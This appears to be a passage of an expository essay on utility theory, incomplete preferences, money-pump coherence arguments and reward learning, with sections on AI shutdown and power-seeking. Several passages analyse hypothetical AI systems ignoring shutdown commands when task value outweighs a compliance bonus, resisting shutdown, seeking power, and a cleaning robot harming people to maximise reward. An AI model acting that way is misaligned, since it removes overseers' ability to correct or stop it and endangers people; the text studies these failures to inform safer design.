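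None of these functions is strict when there are three or more outcomes, so none is an optimisation principle by itself. Hack and colleagues prove that if every function must be strict, no finite set captures majorization for three or more outcomes. An infinite set does, and it can be built by subtracting r times the gambler's best chance from entropy, with a separate function for every positive fraction r and every number of outcomes backed. For single bets, r = 0.01 gives p about 0.944 and q about 0.938, while r = 1 gives p 0.350 and q 0.443. These two functions order the games differently, so majorization doesn't rank them. Other pairs of games need larger values of r to show that they are unranked, and no finite list of values is enough for all pairs. Majorization needs infinitely many functions only if each has to work as an optimisation principle; otherwise n − 1 are enough.

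### Complete rankings with no utility function

A machine can compare every pair of options and still have no utility function. Suppose it ranks plans by their risk of injury and considers speed only when two risks are exactly equal. Its preferences are *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. They are complete and transitive, but if risk and speed can each take any value on a continuous scale, no real-valued utility function represents them.

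To see why, take one slow plan and one fast plan at each level of risk. The fast plan must have the higher utility, so there is an interval of numbers between the two plans' utilities. Intervals for different levels of risk cannot overlap, because the machine prefers every plan with less risk to every plan with more. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But a continuous scale has more levels of risk than there are fractions, so no assignment of utilities can represent the machine's ranking.

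The economist Gérard Debreu found the exact condition for a complete preorder to have a utility function. There must be a countable set of marker options (one that could be written as a list, possibly endless) such that whenever the agent prefers y to x, some marker is at least as good as x and no better than y. Ordinary numbers meet the condition with the fractions as markers. The lexicographic machine fails it because every level of risk needs its own marker, and there are too many levels to list. In a complete ranking any strict monotone is a utility function, so this machine has no optimisation principle either, whereas the casino owner, whose preferences have gaps, does have one.

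This may not matter much for software. As Hack notes, every preorder on a countable set satisfies Debreu's condition, since the options themselves can serve as markers. A computer that stores risk and speed to a fixed number of digits can distinguish only finitely many plans, so a programmer could number them from worst to best.

But such numbers need not predict choices between gambles. Lexicographic priorities can violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom with only three outcomes, as with the booking program that rejected any saving that risked lateness. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) analyses an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative, which violates continuity in the same way.

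A theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954 shows that a list of utilities can represent preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, even if they violate continuity. The agent compares options by the expected value of the first utility and uses the next only to break ties. In a planning example from Shakerinava and colleagues, leaving some locations carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. From one location, the best plan gives up a high reward for a safer route. From another, where both directions are equally safe, it leads to the higher reward. They also show that optimal plans of this kind share many properties with plans that maximise an ordinary reward.

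Rizza explores another way to represent such priorities, which is to keep a single utility but allow values other than real numbers. Real numbers have the *Archimedean* property: enough copies of any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other amount. A *non-Archimedean* utility allows some values to be infinitely larger than others, so no gain in speed could outweigh a difference in safety.

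### Does safe AI need such preferences?

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that designers should want both departures from ordinary utility. They begin with a machine that tries to maximise a person's utility but must learn it from the person's choices. The machine can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may switch it off.

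Benavoli and colleagues argue that forced choices can mislead a machine about what a person wants. Suppose a traveller cares about price and comfort, and ticket x scores 8 for price and 2 for comfort, while ticket y scores 3 and 7. If forced to choose, the traveller picks x when price gets more than half the weight and y when it gets less. If the weight varies a little around one half from day to day, the choice will vary too. A machine that assumes a single utility function treats this variation as error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the machine is also certain what the traveller wants, it will never expect to gain by deferring to someone who makes errors. If the traveller can instead answer that the tickets are incomparable, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, provided the traveller is otherwise rational. Learning several utilities seems feasible on a small scale, since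 in one demonstration their software recovered two hidden utilities from 100 choices among 60 options.

This is a good criticism of the usual method of training language models on human preferences, in which annotators must pick one of two answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise object that a single utility ignores values people cannot weigh against each other, and propose utilities that are vectors or intervals. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to make the trade-off. But the proof does not quite establish that safety requires incomplete preferences. The same paper's results imply that a machine with a single-utility model may still defer if it is uncertain enough about that utility. Whether others could exploit a machine with gaps in its preferences is a separate question.

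The case for non-Archimedean preferences concerns shutdown. A machine should stop when told to, should neither block nor provoke the command, and should otherwise do its job well. One could add a bonus to its utility for complying with whichever command the person has given. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth up to 30. With three tasks left, the machine complies because they are worth at most 90, but with four left, ignoring the command could be worth 120. An infinite bonus would fix this but make the machine useless, because every compliant plan would score infinity and the machine could not tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexicographic utility, which ranks plans by compliance first and compares their task value only when compliance is equal.

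Their example shows that a finite bonus is enough for a fixed set of tasks. It can also be enough for an endless series if later tasks count for less. If the first task is worth 30 and each later one is worth at most 90 per cent of the one before, the total can never exceed 300, so a bonus of 301 always wins. A lexicographic rule is not the only solution, but it is more convenient because nobody has to calculate the maximum total.

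Strict priority also causes problems under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot whose first priority is "do not kill" might refuse to drive anywhere, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They reply that a shutdown command is much clearer than a ban on harm, and that people can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. That helps, but the machine still has to notice the command. If checking for messages once more raised the chance of noticing it from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent, a machine with strictly lexicographic preferences would check again before booking a ticket, and might never book one.

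Two other problems remain open. The guarantees can fail when the machine and the person hold different beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues accept this objection, which they credit to Garber and others. They also leave to future work the question of how to build a lexicographic utility into an actual system.

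## The argument that incoherent agents can be exploited

Many AI safety researchers have expected that capable machines will not keep gaps in their preferences or otherwise violate the axioms of expected utility. They argue that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms can lose money through a series of trades, each of which it is willing to make. Researchers call preferences that satisfy the axioms *coherent*, so they call this the coherence argument.

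### The premises and where they come from

A strategy is *dominated* if some other available strategy is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless an observer can describe it as maximising expected utility.
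2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So an observer will be able to describe sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

Thornley traces the argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who gave a version in 2007. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro wrote that a system can always represent its preferences with expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in several essays, including *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an incoherent agent pays a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back.

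People who accept this convergence claim often predict that advanced agents will acquire resources and resist shutdown. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that such predictions need the further premise that knowing an agent maximises expected utility helps to predict its behaviour. The twitching robot example shows that this premise holds only if something limits what the agent's utility can depend on.

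### A money pump against circular preferences

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. Suppose a booking program compares any two tickets by counting which is better on more of three criteria. It ranks three tickets like this:

| Ticket | Speed | Legroom | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
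| C | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |

Suppose a program compares tickets on speed, legroom and quiet, and prefers whichever ticket is better on at least two of the three. Ticket B beats A on speed and legroom, C beats B on speed and quiet, and A beats C on legroom and quiet, so the program prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If it will pay a dollar to swap any ticket for one it prefers, a trader can take it from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. The program then holds the ticket it started with and has three dollars less. After ten rounds it has lost 30 dollars.

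The pump works only if the program's preferences are about which ticket it ends up with, unlike those of the traveller who paid to fly to Paris and back. The program must also fail to look ahead. Suppose it knows that the trader will make exactly three offers and will leave after any refusal. It can then reason backwards. If it held C, it would pay for A, so accepting C would leave it with A and three dollars less. It would rather keep B, so it will refuse C. Accepting the first offer therefore means paying one dollar to swap A for B, which it prefers, so it accepts and the pump fails. Philosophers have responded by designing pumps for agents that know every offer in advance. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most extensive attempt to defend the axioms this way.

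### What the theorems cover

Thornley objects that no theorem supports the argument's opening premise. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage link axioms to utility functions, not to exploitation. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at an agent's stated probabilities that loses the agent money whatever happens. Dutch book theorems show that an agent is open to such a set of bets exactly when its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. But an agent whose beliefs obey those laws could still have gaps or cycles in its preferences.

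The complete class theorem comes closest. In the original ticket example, the connecting journey has a utility of 100 if the connection holds and 20 if it fails, while the direct train has a utility of 80 either way. Add a coach with a utility of 70 if the connection holds and 60 if it fails. The direct train beats the coach in both cases, so choosing the coach is a dominated strategy. The coach also never has the highest expected utility, whatever the probability that the connection holds, because the connecting journey is best above 75 per cent and the direct train is best below it. In general, according to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances.

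However, this calculation started from utilities. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it gives an agent with incomplete preferences no reason to complete them. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness too, and so treated a ranking without cycles as if it covered every pair of options. Omohundro's case for independence simplified an argument by Green (1987), who assumed all the other axioms and claimed to provide "only a qualified bolstering" of independence.

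### A pump against incomplete preferences

Money pumps might still do what the theorems cannot. Completeness matters most here, because Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume it.

Thornley credits the simplest money pump against incomplete preferences to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose a booking program doesn't rank a cheap ticket, A, against a comfortable one, B. Let A− be ticket A with a one-dollar booking fee. The program prefers A to A−, but a dollar doesn't settle the comparison with B, so it doesn't rank A− against B either. If the program starts with A and a trader offers B in exchange, it may accept, because it doesn't prefer A to B. If the trader then offers A− for B, it may accept again. It now has A−, although it could have kept A.

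This pump is weaker than the circular one because the program could have refused either trade without acting against its preferences. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023), a paper about machines with unbreakable constraints, also notes that agents with incomplete preferences may choose dominated strategies but don't have to.

Thornley proposes a rule that blocks the money pump. Under this rule, the program never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has swapped A for B, it has turned down A, so it keeps B rather than swapping it for A−, which is worse than A.

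Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them. Suppose an agent turns down A in order to choose later between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule leaves only C, which would go against the agent's preferences if it preferred B to C. But since it prefers A to B, transitivity means that it would also prefer A to C. Both later options would then be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

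Thornley also discusses a defence from John Wentworth, in which an agent trades only when it strictly prefers the new option to what it has. The booking program would then keep A throughout. But suppose a trader offers B for A and then, only if the program accepts, offers A with a one-dollar refund for B. Wentworth's rule prevents the first trade, so the program misses the refund, while Thornley's rule allows both trades.

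### Testing the rule's assumptions

In practice, machines rarely know every offer they will receive. The rule still blocks the simple pump, because a program that remembers A will refuse A−. But an agent that gives up A in the hope of something better may find that only worse options remain. Thornley replies that the same can happen to a utility maximiser, and that the fault lies with the agent's mistaken beliefs. That is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but it is less helpful for predicting what real machines will do. In the comments, Thornley admitted to being less convinced than before that such predictions can reasonably assume foresight.

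One commenter pointed out that gambles cause another problem. Suppose an agent turns down $10 in favour of a 90 per cent chance of $100, and loses. The rule then requires it to refuse an offer of $9, since $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. Thornley agreed, and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has not learned the result of any gamble in the meantime.

The assumption of transitivity also needs support. The circular pump exploits only cyclic preferences, and an agent can violate transitivity without having them. It might prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C. Another commenter proposed a pump for this case. The agent first chooses between A and C. If it picks C, it then pays a penny to swap C for B and another penny to swap B for A. It ends up with A, which it could have chosen at the start, and has two pennies less.

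Thornley answered that an agent with foresight would see that choosing C leads to A minus two pennies, and would choose A immediately. The commenter replied that such an agent would even pay a penny to get A immediately, and so would pay to avoid having more options, although it might have chosen C without the later offers. Thornley was inclined to call this behaviour irrational but noted that it is not dominated. The commenter thought it was close enough to being dominated to justify keeping transitivity.

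Charlie Steiner, also in the comments, raised an objection that applies to the whole strategy. He argued that an agent with a memory and this rule would look from the outside as if its preferences were complete. Thornley agreed that once an agent has chosen A over B, it must act as if it prefers A to a slightly worse version of B, but he said it can still have a preferential gap between A and B itself, or between A and a slightly better version of B. After a wide enough variety of choices, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but Thornley thought this could take a very long time or never happen.

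If it did happen, the agent's final ranking would depend on the order in which it received its offers as well as its original preferences. One commenter suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it were following a utility function drawn at random from a set. Thornley thought that sounded right. This resembles the multi-utility representation of a ranking with gaps. An observer could fit a utility function to the agent's behaviour in one series of trades, but might need a different one for the next.

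### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson tries to show that incomplete preferences are irrational even though the simple pump is optional. In Thornley's summary, the argument runs as follows:

- When the program has B and the trader offers A−, accepting is not irrational, since the program doesn't prefer B. It makes no difference that A used to be available, because whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Gustafsson calls this principle *decision-tree separability*.
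- Making both trades is irrational, because the program ends up with A− when it could have had A.
- Any irrational series of choices includes at least one irrational choice.
- The irrational choice must therefore be giving up A. An agent should keep A rather than go on to a choice between B and A−.

Gustafsson uses this last requirement to build a pump in which the agent's preferences force it into a loss at every step.

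The weakest step is separability, the requirement that an agent ignore options it can no longer reach. An agent that follows Thornley's rule violates it, because whether the agent accepts A− depends on whether it has already turned down A. Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, but the coherence argument needs the factual claim that advanced agents *will* satisfy separability. Thornley sees no reason to expect this of agents that could protect themselves by remembering what they have turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that rationality requires separability.

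Separability has some appeal. People who finish a bad meal because they have paid for it seem mistaken to let the past influence them. A program that keeps no record of earlier offers satisfies separability automatically, so if its preferences have gaps, the simple pump can exploit it. Thornley's defence is therefore available only to agents with some memory of what they have turned down.

The requirement to keep A is also questionable in itself. One commenter imagined an agent that doesn't rank apples against bananas. Gustafsson's reasoning implies that it should take a banana now rather than go on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. But it could go on and take the apple. The commenter suspected that the requirement seems plausible only because people treat unranked options as equally good. If the apple and the original banana were equally good, even a small risk of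 ending up with the worse banana would be reason enough to take the banana now, but it need not be when the agent doesn't rank the two.

Sami Petersen (2023) made Thornley's reply more formal. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Petersen proposed a rule for making a series of choices that prevents any money pump from exploiting an agent with incomplete preferences. This doesn't show that a trained machine would follow the rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences, only that the gaps could be filled to produce a complete, coherent ranking.

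The case for continuity has a different weakness. Bales observes that nobody has produced a true money pump against agents that violate it. The nearest thing involves an agent like the booking program that rejects any saving that carries a risk of lateness. That program will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk, and the same penny to avoid a 1 per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk and so on, as the benefit shrinks towards nothing. This may be foolish, but the program gets a lower risk for each penny, so its loss is not guaranteed.

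Bales also doubts that an adversary could easily exploit such an agent. Suppose a stranger promises infinite value for £100. An agent that cares about infinite value would have to consider whether the stranger is lying and whether spending the £100 another way would do more for its goal.

### Do the theorems still bear on coherence?

In one of many replies to Thornley's post, Oliver Habryka objected that the theorems it lists are real theorems and clearly relevant to coherence. Habryka argued that by the same reasoning one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because their assumptions don't hold for every voting system. Thornley was happy for others to use "coherence theorem" more loosely, but replied that theorems in the looser sense don't support the conclusion that advanced agents will be utility maximisers. Habryka has a point about the post's title, but Thornley's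 objection to the argument still holds.

Habryka also doubted that many people believe advanced AI must be perfectly coherent. A powerful system could violate the axioms in some trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that the target was a weaker claim, that every agent that is not a utility maximiser would choose a dominated strategy in *at least one* possible situation. An agent that follows Thornley's rule is meant to be a counterexample even to this claim.

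Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing steps. He argued that agents with circular preferences lose money, and that agents that leave some goods unranked won't object if a trader swaps those goods in whichever direction completes a money pump. That leaves only agents with complete and transitive preferences, and the complete class theorem covers them. But this works only if an agent will accept any swap between unranked goods, and Thornley's rule prevents that.

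Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's case to pointing out that nobody can exploit a rock, since it has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that was neither coherent nor dominated. Thornley replied that one can imagine an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A− and ranks neither against B. This answers the question of whether such an agent is logically possible, but leaves open whether anyone would end up building one.

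One commenter offered a more modest defence of the conclusion. Utility maximisers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, so people who try to build the most powerful agent they can will probably get something close to one. Thornley thought this could well be right, but mainly wanted to reject the view that even if people built a powerful agent of another kind, the threat of exploitation would probably turn it into a maximiser later.

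### How strong is the pressure?

Grace defends a weaker conclusion, that incoherence creates pressure to change. An agent that notices its own waste has a reason to revise its preferences. Its makers have a similar reason to revise them or to select systems that waste less. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a more restricted membership than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to weigh them more consistently.

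Grace expects such reforms to leave an agent's goals roughly unchanged. For example, an agent that is unsure whether to buy red balls at prices between 10 and 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. A more coherent agent would also waste less, and so tend to pursue its goals more forcefully. But Grace doesn't estimate how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that it has not made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

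In the example of the balls, if the agent's uncertainty about the price is a gap, the agent could also keep the gap and use Thornley's rule to avoid losses. Waste therefore gives an agent a reason to do something, but not necessarily to fill its gaps.

Bales asks whether becoming immune to money pumps would be worthwhile. The benefit is small unless somebody knows about the flaw in an agent's preferences, wants to exploit it and is able to. Even then, coherence offers limited protection, because most exploitation works in other ways. Fraudsters could still exploit a perfectly coherent agent by giving it false information, and skilled investors could profit from trading with it because they know more than it does.

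Pursuing coherence has drawbacks. It takes effort that could go into something else, such as better financial reasoning. Exact maximisation can also require an impossible amount of computation, though a machine may be able to approximate it. And an incoherent agent may not want a coherent successor. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its replacement. A coherent replacement must lack one of these preferences. It might instead prefer A to C and pay to exchange C for A, which the original system would see as paying for something worse.

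Bales notes that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences in the same way as the booking program's method of counting criteria. Yet companies with such boards survive in competitive markets. Either exploitation rarely happens or voting has benefits that make up for the losses. Companies are not AI systems, but the example counts against the idea that competition quickly eliminates incoherent decision-makers.

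Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI systems to behave more like utility maximisers, especially in situations that they meet often and where exploitation is a real danger. This is close to Grace's position, and it is the version of the coherence argument that the evidence best supports. Bales differs from Thornley in suspecting that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds if the aim is only to model how an agent behaves. Bales does not develop this suggestion, but the suggestion fits well with Steiner's objection that memory can make gaps in an agent's preferences hard to see from the outside.

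Makers can also apply pressure in the opposite direction. Barrington proposes training AI systems to obey absolute constraints, and argues that the threat of money pumps would not make the systems abandon these constraints. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. Training would penalise a medical system for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. The system could not earn more reward by learning to maximise the value of outcomes, because the reward depends on the risks it takes as well as the results.

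Barrington's agents ignore very small risks of breaking a constraint, since otherwise they could hardly do anything, and this makes them violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose an agent that must never kill is pointing a revolver at someone, and one of the revolver's 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, many other people will die unless the agent fires. If the agent knew the chamber was loaded, the constraint would forbid firing. If it knew the chamber was empty, it would have no reason to fire, since that would only frighten the person. But when it doesn't know, the 1 per cent risk of killing may be small enough to ignore, and the agent then has reason to fire because it might save many lives. Barrington argues that this pattern makes sense for an agent that doesn't judge its acts by outcomes alone. The argument doesn't settle whether training would produce an agent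 with the intended constraint.

### Shutdown and power

If exploitation inevitably led advanced agents to complete their preferences, designers would gain little from building agents with incomplete ones. *The Shutdown Problem*, a 2024 post by Thornley, proposes building such agents by training them to have no preference between a shorter and a longer operating life. Resisting shutdown usually takes effort or resources. For an agent that ranks only futures of the same length, using them up makes each of those futures slightly worse, and operating for longer does not make up for the loss.

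Indifference would not work as well. An agent that was indifferent between early and late shutdown would try to bring about whichever came with a small extra reward. Barrington considers it nearly impossible to balance the rewards precisely enough to prevent this. A gap in the agent's preferences does not require such precise balancing, because a small extra reward for one option would not make the agent prefer it.

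Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a similar use for gaps in the preferences of general-purpose assistants. If an assistant's utility is the sum of its rewards over every task its user sets, it has a reason to persuade the user to set easier tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving assistants preferences that are complete within each task but not across tasks.

Steiner's objection matters more for these proposals than for the abstract argument. If past choices gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences, an agent that started with no preference about when it shuts down might come to act as if it had one. Designers would need to test for this over long periods of use.

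The coherence argument also affects predictions about whether machines will seek power. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility but doubts that the coherence argument justifies this assumption. He defines power in terms of the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. In the simplest sense, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. An agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose the more powerful position.

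If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set. It contains an improvement on the agent's favourite lottery from the smaller set, with slightly more probability on a better outcome and slightly less on a worse one. An agent with incomplete preferences could make the same improvement, as long as it obeys independence and prefers at least one outcome to another. So giving up completeness does not by itself remove this reason to expect power-seeking.

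Most real choices are less clear-cut, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, with the others at one sixth each. An agent that gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0 has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and about 0.83 in the second. For an agent that gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, the expected utilities are about 0.33 and 0.5. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose when nothing is known about their goals.

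The prediction that an agent will seek power is strongest when the agent has a good chance of gaining almost total control, since no position is better than one from which it can bring about any outcome it likes. The prediction is much weaker in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent may want.

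## Whether training by reward produces utility maximisers

Training could turn a machine into a utility maximiser even if no one threatened to exploit it. Reinforcement learning changes a system in ways that tend to earn it more *reward*, the number that scores its actions. If this continued until no further improvement was possible, the optimisation principle would hold, with reward in place of utility. But learning may stop short of the maximum, and a system that earns plenty of reward may be pursuing something other than reward.

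### When learning finds the best policy

The system observes its situation, or *state*, and takes an action. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The formal aim is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the booking program can pay £30 for a railcard that saves £12 on each of its next three trips, and its reward is the money it saves. With γ = 0.9, the return from buying the card is −30 + 10.80 + 9.72 + 8.75 = −0.73, so the best policy is not to buy. With γ = 0.95, the return is about 2.52, so the best policy is to buy. Expected return is a kind of expected utility in which the outcomes are whole sequences of events.

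Researchers have proved that some methods learn the best policy for small problems. One of them, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. After each action, the program moves the matching entry slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest entry for the new state. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the correct values if there are finitely many states and actions, the environment stays fixed, the program keeps trying every action in every state, and its adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. The program can then follow the best policy by picking the action with the highest entry in each state.

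The condition about trying everything matters even when there are only two tickets. Suppose the connection now holds 90 per cent of the time, so the connecting ticket is worth 92 on average and the direct one 80. If a program tries each once, happens to miss the connection, and from then on buys whichever ticket has the better record, it will buy direct tickets forever.

Large language models meet almost none of these conditions. The state is all the text so far, and there are far too many possible texts for a table, so the model has to generalise. A change to its weights that improves one answer also alters others. Training samples a tiny fraction of the possible answers and then stops. The environment may change as users adapt or developers replace the scoring process, and other learning agents can prevent a system from converging. Many training runs also penalise the model for moving far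 from its starting behaviour, so their objective is not simply to maximise reward. The proofs therefore support the convergence claim for small, fixed, fully explored environments, but for language models they suggest at most a tendency towards maximising reward.

### Which goals a reward can express

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward the agent receives. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that if McCarthy and Sutton were both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

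The textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. As with the twitching robot, it is trivially true if the goal is simply to follow a particular policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can then give +1 for every action that matches the policy and −1 for every action that doesn't.

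Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) or between lotteries over histories. They conclude that a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the latest observation and action, can express such a preference exactly when the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*.

The fifth axiom concerns an event t that could come before either of two histories, A and B. The agent must prefer "t then A" to "t then B" by γ(t) times as much as it prefers A to B. Comparisons between lotteries give "times as much" a meaning. For instance, suppose that a traveller will have either a pleasant trip or a dull one, with equal chances, and that a ten-minute queue will come before one of them. If γ for the queue is 1, the traveller must not care which trip it delays. When all five axioms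 hold, there is a utility function such that

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The utility of a history is the reward for its first event plus the discounted utility of the rest. The discount may vary from event to event, but it can't be negative. An event can therefore weaken or remove a preference between two continuations, but not reverse it.

### Why "do the same thing twice" is not expressible

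Some ordinary goals break this rule. Suppose a traveller books an outward and a return journey, each with company L or company R, and wants both with the same company to avoid dealing with two refund departments. The reward for each booking depends only on that booking. Write a for the rewards on the outward journey and b for those on the return:

- value(LL) = a(L) + b(L)
- value(RR) = a(R) + b(R)
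- value(LR) = a(L) + b(R)
- value(RL) = a(R) + b(L)

The first two lines contain the same four rewards as the last two, so

value(LL) + value(RR) = value(LR) + value(RL).

If LL and RR were each worth more than both mixed bookings, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. Discounting doesn't change this. The traveller prefers L for the return after travelling out with L, but R after travelling out with R, and the fifth axiom forbids this reversal.

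Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, were the first to study such cases systematically. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express. One reverses the traveller's goal by accepting only policies that take different actions in two states. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and detect when none does.

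Letting the program's state include the company it chose for the outward journey easily solves the traveller's problem, because the reward for the return booking can then depend on both choices. The state could even include the entire history. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are then enough without the fifth, since the reward for each event can be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But as Bowling and colleagues note, an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

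Abel and colleagues also describe a task in which the agent must choose a particular action in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case because, in their framework, policies that lead to identical histories are equally good. That seems reasonable for a booking program, but less so for a machine that people want to behave well in an emergency, even if the emergency never happens.

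Extra memory does not help with goals that violate the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues give the example of maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose an employer wants the fastest trips it can get for an average of at most £50 each. Ticket A costs £50 and saves one hour, B costs £60 and saves two hours, and C costs £30 and saves nothing. The employer prefers A to B, because B exceeds the budget. But a coin toss between B and C costs £45 on average and saves an average of one hour, while a toss between A and C costs £40 and saves half an hour. Both tosses fit the budget, so the employer prefers the one with B. Mixing each ticket with C reverses the preference, which violates independence.

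Risk aversion causes a different problem, because the best choice can depend on what the agent has already received. In another of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a heavy enough penalty on variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do this only if its state includes the first number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express goals with several objectives, risk-sensitive goals, and "modal" goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

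*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a designer who relies on reward rules out goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. So designers cannot use a single reward to represent the casino owner's unranked games, or to give absolute priority to obeying a shutdown command.

### "Reward is enough" and a reply

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". One of their examples is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. To do this, it would have to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, remember where they are, predict mess from conversation and persuade children to make less of it. In their view, a single simple reward would therefore produce perception, memory, language and social skill.

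Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answered that the robot might instead destroy the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents, since that would keep the kitchen clean forever. People have to supply constraints from outside to prevent this, because the robot could hardly learn by trial and error that it must not kill. They also have to revise those constraints whenever the household changes, such as when it gets a toddler or a new pet.

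This is a good objection to relying on a simple reward, but not to the convergence claim, because the murderous robot maximises its reward very well. Glukhov's other examples come from economics. The typical innovator can expect little or no gain, and many criminals would earn more in legal work. These cases are evidence against the claim that people maximise wealth, but utility can include other things. Glukhov anticipates this and argues that adding "personal fulfilment" to the reward doesn't explain why only some people find it. This is a fair use of the familiar complaint that a flexible enough utility function fits any behaviour.

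The dispute now looks dated, because language models learned language by predicting text, before any reinforcement learning.

### Selection by reward and desire for reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people confuse what training selects for with what the trained system wants. In a typical training method for language models, the model writes several answers to a question, and an automated *grader* scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The score determines how the weights change, and so which habits grow stronger, but the model need not observe the score.

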